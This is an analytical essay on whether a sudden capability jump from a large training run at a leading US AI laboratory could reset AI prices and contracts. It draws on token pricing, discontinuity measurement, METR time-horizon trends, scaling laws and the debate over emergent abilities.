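# Could a sudden jump in AI capability at a leading US laboratory reset how AI is priced and bought?

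## The claim, and the background needed to judge it

Large language models are programs that produce text, code and other work in response to written requests. A handful of US companies, usually called laboratories, build the strongest ones and sell access to them. Every few months a laboratory releases a better model, sets a price for it and competes with its rivals for businesses, software developers and individual subscribers. Buyers and laboratories have to guess how fast models will improve, because the value of a two-year contract depends on what will be on sale next year, and the right price for a model depends on what rivals will soon offer.

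The claim is that one large training run at a leading US laboratory could produce a model so far ahead of trend that those guesses would fail, and that prices, contracts and competition in AI would then have to be reset. The argument is that laboratories keep spending more on training, and at some point a very large run might bring a much larger improvement than expected. Rivals would need time to match it, and meanwhile buyers would want the better model badly enough to pay for it, which would lead to new prices and contract terms.

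The claim is more useful if read to mean that this chain of events is probable enough that a buyer negotiating a contract, or a laboratory planning its prices, should allow for it. If "could" meant only that the events are possible, the claim would be hard to refute, since almost anything could happen.

### Five premises

For the claim to hold, five things have to be true:

1. A jump in capability occurs.
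2. A large pretraining run causes it (pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of making a model).
3. The laboratory keeps its lead for some time.
4. Buyers gain enough from the better model to pay more for it.
5. Prices and contracts change lastingly as a result.

The claim depends on a jump, because if models improve quickly but steadily, buyers and rivals can anticipate next year's model and plan for it. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single advance that would have taken much longer at the earlier rate of progress. A long record of major releases that all stayed close to the trend set by earlier ones would be strong evidence against such a jump, though it could not rule out a first exception.

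The cause of a jump affects how quickly rivals could copy it. Very few companies can pay for the largest pretraining runs, so a jump that depended on one would be hard to copy quickly. If the jump came instead from a clever method in a later stage of training, rivals might reproduce it with the models they already have, and counting data centres would be the wrong way to watch for it. Evidence against the premise that large pretraining runs cause such jumps would be record-sized runs that produced models close to trend, or jumps traced to something other than pretraining.

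A laboratory can charge for being ahead only until a rival offers an equally capable model. For a jump in capability to reset how AI is priced and bought, that lead must be long compared with the time buyers take to react. An organisation that renews its software contracts once a year, for example, can wait out a six-week lead. If rivals regularly catch up before prices and contracts change, a jump will not have this effect, however large it is.

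A firm that uses a model to sort invoices gains nothing from higher scores on difficult tests alone if its current model already sorts invoices well. To be worth more to a buyer, a better model has to finish work that the old one could not, or finish work with less checking and fewer failures. If most buyers stayed with cheaper models when a much better one was available, that would be good evidence against the premise for those buyers. It might still hold for others, such as drug companies or security teams.

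A price reset is a lasting change in the level of prices or in the unit that sellers charge for, such as a move from charging per word processed to charging per finished task. An ordinary launch premium does not count, because it is temporary. If prices fell back to their earlier path once rivals caught up, and organisations renewed on the same terms as before, there would have been no reset. The claim also requires a jump in capability to cause the reset, so a reset caused by slow improvement or a price war would not support it.

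The claim holds only if all five premises are true, which makes it more demanding than it sounds. To use invented numbers, if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. If one of those chances were 20% instead, the total would fall to about 8%. A strong case that capability can jump therefore settles much less than half of the question.

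### How a laboratory makes a model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters, which start out random. The laboratory collects an enormous amount of text, including web pages, books and computer code, and splits it into short pieces called tokens. A token is roughly four characters, or three quarters of an English word, according to Puter's developer guide *Gemini API Pricing* (2026).

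In pretraining the model learns to predict this text. At each position in a passage, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training software compares this prediction with the actual next token. The error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token, so it is 0.69 if that probability was 50% and 2.30 if it was 10%. The software then calculates how each parameter contributed to the error and shifts all of them slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns a good deal of grammar, fact, programming and reasoning, because all of these help with prediction. The pretraining loss is the average error on text the model has not seen before, so a lower loss means better prediction.

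A freshly pretrained model is good at continuing a document but rather poor at following instructions. Later training, especially reinforcement learning, changes that. In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at each task, such as writing a program that has to pass a set of tests. A grader, which may be an automatic check, a person or another model, scores the attempts. The software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the kinds of attempts that scored well more likely. Laboratories use this stage to make models better at solving problems and to shape how they behave.

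Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. A common rule of thumb puts pretraining at about six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. An invented model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text would need about

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

Doubling either the parameters or the text doubles the compute, which requires roughly twice as many chips or twice as many weeks. Laboratories therefore rarely start their largest pretraining runs and plan them long in advance. They can repeat the later training much more often, and several products may come from one pretrained model. A new product does not necessarily involve a new pretraining run, so a jump in a finished model's capability does not by itself show which stage of training produced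 it.

### The leading laboratories and their models

Three US laboratories are in front as of December 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Anthropic's strongest public model is Claude Fable 5.2. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, calls it the company's most capable generally available model for technical fields, but advises customers to start with Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday work. OpenAI's strongest public model is GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company released on 17 November together with the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

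Google names its Gemini 4 models after chemical elements. Anthropic compares its own models with Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Neon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon*, is one level below Carbon. According to Google's figures, reported in Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026), Neon is three times as fast as Carbon at roughly 60% of the cost.

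Any customer can buy these models. Anthropic also sells Claude Mythos 5.2, but only to organisations it has vetted, mainly for defensive cybersecurity and life sciences research. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, and their test results differ because safeguards limit Fable 5.2 in risky areas. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2's predecessor, Mythos 5, as an upgrade to Claude Mythos Preview, the April 2026 model that provides the fullest recent case of a possible jump.

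All of these are on sale to somebody, but the leading laboratories also hold stronger models they have not released, which complicates the idea of a lead. A laboratory may finish training a remarkable model, keep it inside the company for months, offer it to a few chosen customers and only then sell it openly. Rivals can use all that time to catch up, while most buyers have nothing new to pay for.

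### How laboratories sell their models

The most transparent way to price AI is by the token. A customer's software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and the seller counts the tokens going in and coming out. The seller publishes a price per million tokens, called the list price, for each, and output costs several times as much as input. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Google Cloud charges for that reasoning at the output rate, according to its price list, *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*.

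List prices are subject to surcharges and discounts. Fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 runs at up to 2.5 times the normal speed and costs twice as much, and Anthropic adds 10% for customers who need the processing to stay in the United States. Work that can wait can be batch processed on the company's own API at half the standard rate, according to Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), which lists prices in force from 31 August.

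Individuals and small teams mostly pay a subscription for access to a range of models, up to a usage limit. In October 2026 the $100 and $200 ChatGPT Pro plans included GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the current model, at no extra charge but with a cap on messages, according to *GPT-6 Astra Price* (2026), a blog post by the computing company Yotta Labs. So a subscriber may see no change in price when a much better model arrives. The seller can instead change the cap or move the model to a more expensive plan.

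Many organisations buy AI models through a cloud company, which rents out computing power and storage. Claude models are available from Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, so Google both competes with Anthropic and distributes its models. Buying through a cloud company usually saves effort more than money, because the organisation already has a contract, a security review and a monthly bill in place. In Anthropic's August price list, Claude Opus 5 had the same standard price on all three clouds as on Anthropic's own API, $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. The separate Amazon service for US government work cost 20% more. Cloud companies also give discounts to customers who commit to spending a set amount, and Google Cloud advertises such plans next to its model prices.

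Large customers often sign enterprise contracts directly with the laboratory. OpenAI publishes a rate card for enterprise customers that pay by the token, while others still pay in credits. It refers customers to their own agreements for their actual rates and discounts. Published prices are therefore good evidence of laboratories' asking prices, but weaker evidence of what their largest customers pay.

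### What one task costs

The billing rule itself is simple. In OpenAI's version, the charge is

(input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × input rate) + (cached input tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × cached rate) + (output tokens ÷ 1,000,000 × output rate),

where cached input is text that the system has processed recently and can reuse at a lower rate.

Suppose an insurer gives a model a file on a disputed claim and asks for a report. The job uses 200,000 input tokens (about 150,000 English words) and 20,000 output tokens. At $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, with nothing cached, the input costs 0.2 × $5 = $1.00 and the output costs 0.02 × $25 = $0.50, for a total of $1.50. Output makes up a third of the bill, although the job uses only a tenth as many output tokens as input tokens.

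Small changes in how the work is done have a large effect on this figure. If the model writes another 40,000 tokens of reasoning and the seller bills them as output, the task costs $2.50. If half of all attempts fail and the insurer reruns the job each time, it pays for two attempts on average, or $3.00 at the original length, not counting the cost of having someone read the report. The cost per task is what the buyer spends to get one piece of work finished, including failed attempts and checking, and it can change while the list price stays the same.

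The same invented task illustrates current price levels. Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* that Astra costs the same per token as Claude Fable 5.2. Rojas gave the price of Sol. The Gemini prices are Google Cloud's standard list prices, and the one for Carbon took effect on 1 December.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | The example task |
|---|---|---|---|
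| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $2.40 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 | $20 | $1.20 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $3 | $15 | $0.90 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $0.60 |

The last column assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which in practice they do not. Neon's list price is 75% of Carbon's, but Google puts the cost of Neon's work at roughly 60% of Carbon's. If that comparison uses standard prices, Neon uses about a fifth fewer tokens per task.

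## What counts as a discontinuity

The claim starts with a jump in capability, so testing it requires a way to say how large a jump is. The usual method compares a new result with the earlier trend and converts the difference into time:

size of the discontinuity in years = (observed value − value expected from the trend) ÷ yearly slope of the trend

Suppose the best score on a test has risen by 10 points a year and now stands at 120. Six months later, a laboratory releases a model that scores 140. On the earlier trend, the best score would have been 125 by then. The new model is 15 points ahead, so it has arrived a year and a half early.

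The research group AI Impacts used this measure to study past technologies. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been rising by two units a year, and has now reached 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that actually passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years.

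Expressing the result in years makes it easier to compare tests with different scoring systems. If the makers of a test multiplied every score by ten, the excess and the slope would both grow tenfold, and the result would still be 1.5 years.

### Choosing the trend

The formula's result depends on which trend someone chooses, and that choice is a judgment. Suppose progress in the first example had recently sped up to 20 points over the past year. If we use that slope, the expected score after six months is 130, the excess is 10 points, and the discontinuity shrinks from 18 months to six.

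Real data raise the same problem. The research non-profit METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes half of the time. METR originally estimated that the best models' horizon doubled every seven months, but *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a figure of about 3.5 months for models released in 2024 and 2025. If a model came out seven months after the previous record-holder with a horizon eight times as long, that would be three doublings. On the slower trend, only one doubling would be expected in that time, so the model would be 14 months ahead. On the faster trend, two would be expected, so it would be 3.5 months ahead.

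Whether a model counts as a discontinuity also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four curves to METR's data and found that they matched the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts. If horizons keep doubling at a constant rate, the average forecast for a one-month horizon is September 2028. If the doubling speeds up, it is November 2027. A model that reached one month in November 2027 would therefore be ten months early under the first assumption and on time under the second.

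The choice between an ordinary scale and a logarithmic one, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples, can make an even larger difference. Suppose a horizon grows from 1 hour to 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years, and then to 32 hours the year after. On a log scale, the trend is one doubling a year, so the expected horizon was 16 hours and the new model is one year ahead. On an ordinary scale, the average slope was 7 hours in three years, or about 2.3 hours a year. The expected horizon was then only 10.3 hours, and the excess of 21.7 hours equals more than nine years of progress at that rate. The log scale is clearly right here, because the horizon had grown by the same factor every year. Real trends are rarely this regular, and AI Impacts leaned towards exponential growth in ambiguous cases.

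Measurement error in a single estimate could also hide a real jump or make one appear where none occurred. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to *How to game the METR plot*. The top of that range is about 11 times the bottom, a gap equal to about a year of progress if horizons double every 3.5 months, or two years if they double every seven. Choices in the analysis also affect the estimates more as models complete most of the available tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake lowered recent models' estimated horizons by up to 20%.

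### Four patterns that look alike

Even with a sensible trend, a large gain from one release to the next can mean several things. The scores below are invented, for a test on which the best models have been gaining 10 points a year.

| Pattern | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady progress | 100 | 110 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| One-off step | 100 | 110 | 130 | 140 | 150 |
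| Trend break | 100 | 110 | 130 | 150 | 170 |
| Catch-up (one laboratory's own score) | 80 | 90 | 120 | 130 | 140 |
| Infrequent releases | 100 | 110 | no release | 130 | 140 |

In the catch-up row, a lagging laboratory gains 30 points in a year, which puts it two years ahead of its own trend. But the best models elsewhere already score 120, so the laboratory offers buyers nothing they could not get from another supplier. The test is to compare a new model with the best one from any laboratory, just as AI Impacts built its trends from the best known result at each date. This matters in AI because the lead moves between laboratories. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score per model, for roughly a year from March 2023, and no model has led for as long since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

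Infrequent releases can also make steady progress look like a jump. If nobody releases a model in year 2, the next one gains 20 points at once, which is exactly on trend for two years. Plotting scores against dates instead of version numbers shows this. AI Impacts would not count a discontinuity even if a measure stood still for a century and then made up all the expected progress at once. Buyers may still experience such a release as a jump, but they could have planned for it. Laboratories sometimes hold finished models back, so the date when training ended is a better guide to the pace of research than the release date, if outsiders know it.

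A one-off step and a trend break look the same in year 2, when both rows reach 130, and can be told apart only by later releases. After the step, the best score stays 10 points above the old trend, whereas after the break the gap grows to 20 points and then 30. The difference matters to anyone signing a three-year contract, because after a break, next year's model will be even further above the old trend than the one on sale now.

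Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tested how soon analysts could detect an acceleration in AI progress. They simulated test scores with a sudden speed-up in progress, then fitted two straight lines joined at the date that best fit the data. They counted an acceleration if the second line was steeper than the first by a set ratio. With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. It also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations where the pace hadn't changed, so it is useful mainly as a prompt to look more closely. On real data, it dated the change to April 2024 and found progress 1.95 times as fast afterwards, just short of the threshold of two.

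Analysts can also test which curve best predicts results left out of the fitting. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applied this test to four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently driven by reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Both analyses suggest a faster trend, which is different from a single model jumping ahead of the old trend.

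### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020, looked for abrupt progress in past technologies. The researchers collected about ninety suggested cases by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They kept the cases they could find data for and ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to deaths from syphilis.

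For each new data point, the researchers calculated the discontinuity in years. They recorded discontinuities of at least ten years and called those of at least a hundred years large. Many old trends are so sparse or noisy that almost any new point would fall off the trend line, so a researcher also judged whether each jump clearly departed from an established trend. They called a jump robust if it did.

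*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes a search that found 88 discontinuities of ten years or more, 39 of them large, from 63 separate events. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust.

| Event | What jumped | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern, 1850s | Size of ships | About 400 |
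| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per weight | About 7,000 |
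| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Some of these jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. By then they were already far faster than ships. People who had followed the progress of aeroplanes would have been much less surprised by the jump than people who had followed only the Atlantic record.

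Discontinuities also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends with such changes, 14 had a discontinuity at the time of at least one of them. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 kelvins a year, compared with 0.41 before. Grace calls this pattern a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a discontinuity is a sign that faster progress may follow.

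Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large and robust discontinuity, and such discontinuities occurred at an average rate of about 0.1% per trend per year. Both figures are probably too high for technology in general because the researchers went looking for jumps, and AI Impacts treats its results as a loose upper bound. However, the group studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside those periods, which could bias the figures downward.

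In AI Impacts (2015), 11 of the 16 trends in single product features, such as the size of a ship, had a large discontinuity, compared with none of the six trends in overall product performance. This counts somewhat against the claim, because most buyers need a model that does the whole job well, but six trends is a very small sample.

The measured size of a discontinuity also depends heavily on which past trend is assumed. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of the steeper, hyperbolic curve that warships had been following.

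The ten-year minimum is a more basic difficulty in applying these rates to AI. If time horizons double every seven months, ten years is about 17 doublings, so a model would need a horizon roughly 145,000 times as long as expected to count. A two-year jump could disrupt every AI contract in force and still be too small for the study to count. Neither of the study's two AI trends, chess programs and image recognition, had a ten-year discontinuity. But the best chess program was four years ahead of trend in 2008, and AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, was a few years ahead of a very short trend. The historical record therefore suggests that jumps of ten years or more are rare, but it provides no usable base rate for the smaller jumps that would matter here.

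### Why capability has no natural unit

Jumps in test scores are harder to compare than jumps in the size of ships or pyramids, because a percentage point, unlike a tonne or a metre, can represent different amounts of improvement depending on where it falls on the scale. A model may go from 40% to 50% by getting slightly better at questions it had narrowly missed, while going from 85% to 95% may require it to solve the hardest problems in the set. Some tests also contain faulty questions, which limit how high any score can go.

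Converting scores into years removes differences in unit size, but it doesn't correct for a scale on which some ranges are easier to cross than others. A model that entered an easier range could appear to leap ahead while improving at its usual pace.

Time horizons are meant to avoid this by measuring capability in hours of human work. METR's standard method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a person needs. In a simplified version of it,

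log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the AI's chance of completing a task that takes a person t minutes, α is the AI's ability, and β is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Under this assumption, every doubling of the horizon represents the same gain in ability.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the assumption with results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. They replaced log₂ t with a curve that could bend to fit the data, and used the same curve for every AI. It was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, where longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the AIs. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart.

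To check that they were not fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian fitted the curve to some families of tasks and used it to predict results on others. On average it beat the straight line on all 12 of their accuracy measures. Most of the improvement came from AIs with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation. The two methods nearly agree for the strongest AIs, so the finding affects how we interpret past jumps more than recent ones. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and their own estimates of ability, once rescaled, follow METR's chart almost exactly. The chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where the minutes on its axis are misleading. Nobody knows whether the curve stays straight for tasks beyond the current maximum of about 30 hours.

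It is safer to describe a jump in terms of specific tasks, for instance by reporting that success on four-hour tasks rose from 30% to 60%. That figure is more useful to a buyer than a claim that a model is ten times better. Nguyen and Fithian also plot success at fixed task lengths.

### Jumps in prices and spending

An economic discontinuity is a break in the trend of prices or spending, and the same formula measures it. Suppose the price of having an AI do a certain job has halved every year and is now $8. On that trend, it should be $4 in a year. If a price war cuts it to $1 instead, the price is two halvings, or two years, ahead of trend, even though the models are no better than expected. Cheaper chips could have the same effect, but neither they nor a price war would support the claim that a jump in capability could reset how AI is priced and bought.

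Prices can fall without much change in the product. After the printing press was invented, for example, the real price of books in England dropped sharply, though the books were much the same as before. AI Impacts did not count this as a clear discontinuity, because the price had fallen by a similar amount not long before, apparently when paper replaced parchment.

Among the ten great jumps, a large technical gain often came without a matching economic one. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in explosive power per weight, but AI Impacts found no clear gain in the cost-effectiveness of explosives. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its cargo holds were never full. It lost money for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay telegraph cable.

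The time saved by the first transatlantic telegraph depended on the length of the message. The cable took 16 hours to carry a 98-word message, while the fastest ships took more than a week. But for messages longer than about 1,400 words, a letter was quicker.

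## Why a large training run might produce a jump, and why it might not

The main reason to expect steady progress from larger training runs is that pretraining loss has followed a regular curve. As training compute rises, the loss falls by smaller and smaller amounts, and researchers describe the relationship with an equation called a scaling law:

L(C) = L₀ + a·C^(−b)

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. After "She opened the", no model can predict with certainty whether the next word is "door" or "letter". The rest, a·C^(−b), is the reducible loss. The constant a sets its size, and the exponent b determines how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. In practice b is much smaller than 1, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by much less than a factor of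 ten.

### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known scaling law for language models in 2022, after training more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. It is usually known as the Chinchilla law, after a model they trained using their results. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a chart and fitted the curve again:

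L = 1.8172 + 482.01 ÷ N^0.3478 + 2085.43 ÷ D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A laboratory gets the lowest loss for its money by increasing both at about the same rate, so ten times the compute pays for roughly three times as many parameters and three times as much text. If it does this, the equation reduces to the simpler one above, with L₀ = 1.817 and

b = (0.3478 × 0.3658) ÷ (0.3478 + 0.3658) ≈ 0.178.

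The table below starts from 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations, the compute of the invented model described earlier. The last column converts the loss back into the probability the model typically gives the right next token.

| Training compute | Reducible loss | Total loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10²⁵ | 0.081 | 1.898 | 15.0% |
| Ten times as much | 0.054 | 1.871 | 15.4% |
| A hundred times as much | 0.036 | 1.853 | 15.7% |

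Ten times the compute removes a third of the reducible loss but lowers total loss by only 1.4%. The next tenfold increase costs far more and lowers the loss by less. A small fall in total loss can still mean a noticeably better model, since no model can remove most of the loss that remains. But loss doesn't drop suddenly at any point on the curve, so a laboratory can get far ahead on it only by using many times more compute than the trend suggests.

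The curve's constants are much less certain than its general shape. The example extends the curve well beyond the models used to fit it, most of which had fewer than 16 billion parameters. Besiroglu and colleagues found that Hoffmann's fitting software had stopped too early, so it gave a floor of 1.69 instead of 1.82. An earlier law, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), had no floor and an exponent of about 0.054, so ten times the compute would cut the total loss by about 12%. The two laws roughly agree over the range of the early experiments and diverge outside it.

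*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports experiments in which a single curve of this kind fitted poorly, and a combination of a steep early curve and a much flatter later one fitted better. Changing the assumed floor also moved the single curve's exponent from 0.048 to 0.074. An outsider could therefore badly misjudge the result of a very large run and mistake an ordinary result for a jump, even if progress is smooth.

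A laboratory can make a better prediction because it can fit the curve to its own smaller runs. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on its internal codebase from models trained with at most 1/10,000 of the compute. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results. If that is typical, a company that starts a large run knows roughly what loss to expect, while its customers and rivals may not.

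### Compute arrives in lumps

Laboratories have to wait for a new data centre to open before they can enlarge their biggest training run, so its size grows in steps rather than a little every month. Once the data centre opens, they may be able to train with many times more compute than before.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would have used around half of them for three months, while the company also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. He did not expect anyone to complete a new run of that size until 2027.

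A model trained after a long wait for a new data center is ahead of the compute trend only if its training run grew faster than the trend during the wait. Suppose the largest runs have been growing fourfold a year, and a laboratory waits two years for its next one. On trend, that run would use 16 times as much compute as the last, and the model would be a normal advance released after a longer gap. If the run uses 100 times as much, it has about six times the expected compute, which puts it roughly 16 months ahead.

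Getting so far above the trend is difficult. A hundredfold increase in training compute every two years would require a laboratory's computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which Josh You considers unrealistic. Even one every three years would require almost fivefold annual growth. Laboratories can also put their chips to other uses while they build capacity for a larger run. In 2025 OpenAI put more effort into reasoning instead of holding back GPT-5 until it had the capacity for a record run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor.

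A record training run may also disappoint, as GPT-4.5 did in early 2025, or its benefits may reach customers through a different model. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, written in late 2024, discusses Claude 3.5 Opus, a large model that Anthropic trained but did not release. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the model performed well and that Anthropic used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The press reported that large runs at all three leading laboratories had fallen short of expectations. Both accounts could be true, but if Opus had been dramatically better, Anthropic would have had good reason to sell it at a high price.

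### Long tasks have thresholds

Even if a model improves smoothly, its usefulness on a long task can change abruptly. Suppose a task has a number of steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of success is then the per-step reliability multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Steps in the task | 97% reliable per step | 99% | 99.9% |
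|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 5% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% |

On a 100-step task, a model with 97% reliability per step is almost useless, while one with 99.9% might replace a good deal of human work. Someone who looked only at the per-step figures might think the two models were nearly the same.

However, anyone who also tests the models on shorter tasks can see the change coming. The model that succeeds at 5% of 100-step tasks already completes 74% of 10-step tasks. Buyers have tasks of different lengths, so rising reliability would gradually make more work possible across the market. Real models can also correct some of their own mistakes, which makes the threshold less sharp than in the table.

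A larger pretraining run may not be enough to cross such a threshold either. If mistakes per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, going from 97% to 99% reliability per step would mean cutting mistakes to a third, which would take about 470 times the compute on the curve above. Reaching 99.9% would take nearly 200 million times as much as staying at 97%. This is only an illustration, because nobody has shown that mistakes follow the loss this way, and reinforcement learning can reduce them directly. Still, the calculation suggests that a sudden gain in reliability would probably have to come at least partly from better methods.

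### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had already argued about sudden gains on much simpler tasks. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if large models had it but small ones lacked it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small models' results. On some tasks, including multi-step reasoning and specialised coding, models did no better than random guessing until they reached a certain size, then did much better. If this were the usual pattern, a large training run could produce abilities that nobody had planned for.

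Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric might be creating the jumps. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a test that accepts only an exact answer can show a sharp rise while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. If three successively larger models get each token right 50%, 80% and 95% of the time, they get a complete ten-token answer right 0.1%, 11% and 60% of the time. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler case, in which a hidden score rises evenly with the logarithm of scale, but the test records only whether the score has passed a certain mark, so the result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

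The choice of metric does not seem to explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice exam questions to test versions of models saved partway through pretraining. They measured accuracy, the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the model's probabilities. The last two measures are continuous, so they should not show a jump that comes only from marking answers right or wrong. But all three improved markedly once the pretraining loss fell below a certain level.

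This result partly reconciles the two sides, because an ability can have a threshold even though the loss falls smoothly towards it. Once researchers know the threshold, they can estimate when a planned run will cross it, but they don't have one for an ability that no model has yet shown.

Other evidence for real jumps is harder to weigh. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports abrupt changes in small models, which may not behave like commercial ones. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes abrupt gains on many tasks, but it collected papers by searching for the phrase "Emergent Abilities", which would tend to favor papers that reported such gains.

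Attempts to predict scores have had some success. OpenAI predicted how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a test of writing short Python programs, using models trained with at most 1/1,000 as much compute as GPT-4. The researchers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by difficulty. For each group, they averaged the logarithm of the success rate, which can show a small model improving from one success in 10,000 attempts to one in 1,000, even though both rates would look like zero on an ordinary chart. The predictions were mostly close, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

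The method works only on problems that every model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, so it leaves out those that the smaller models never solve, where a jump would matter most. OpenAI also reported a reversed trend on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can judge a decision without being swayed by its outcome. Scores had been falling as models got larger, but GPT-4 did much better. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Ganguli and colleagues, who argued in 2022 that people can predict that models will improve with scale, but not which capabilities will appear or when.

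Schaeffer's reply is more reassuring to forecasters than to people planning purchases. Buyers often need a complete, correct answer, and a program that is 95% right may be useless to them. A smoother metric gives buyers earlier warning of a change in what the model can do for them, but the change may still be sudden.

### Improvements that wait for the next run

Laboratories keep finding ways to get more from the same compute, such as better training text or better ways to adjust a model's parameters. They can't add most of these to a model that has finished pretraining. Transformer quotes Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, on the need to test methods in smaller experiments before committing to a large run. A large run may therefore combine a year or more of discoveries.

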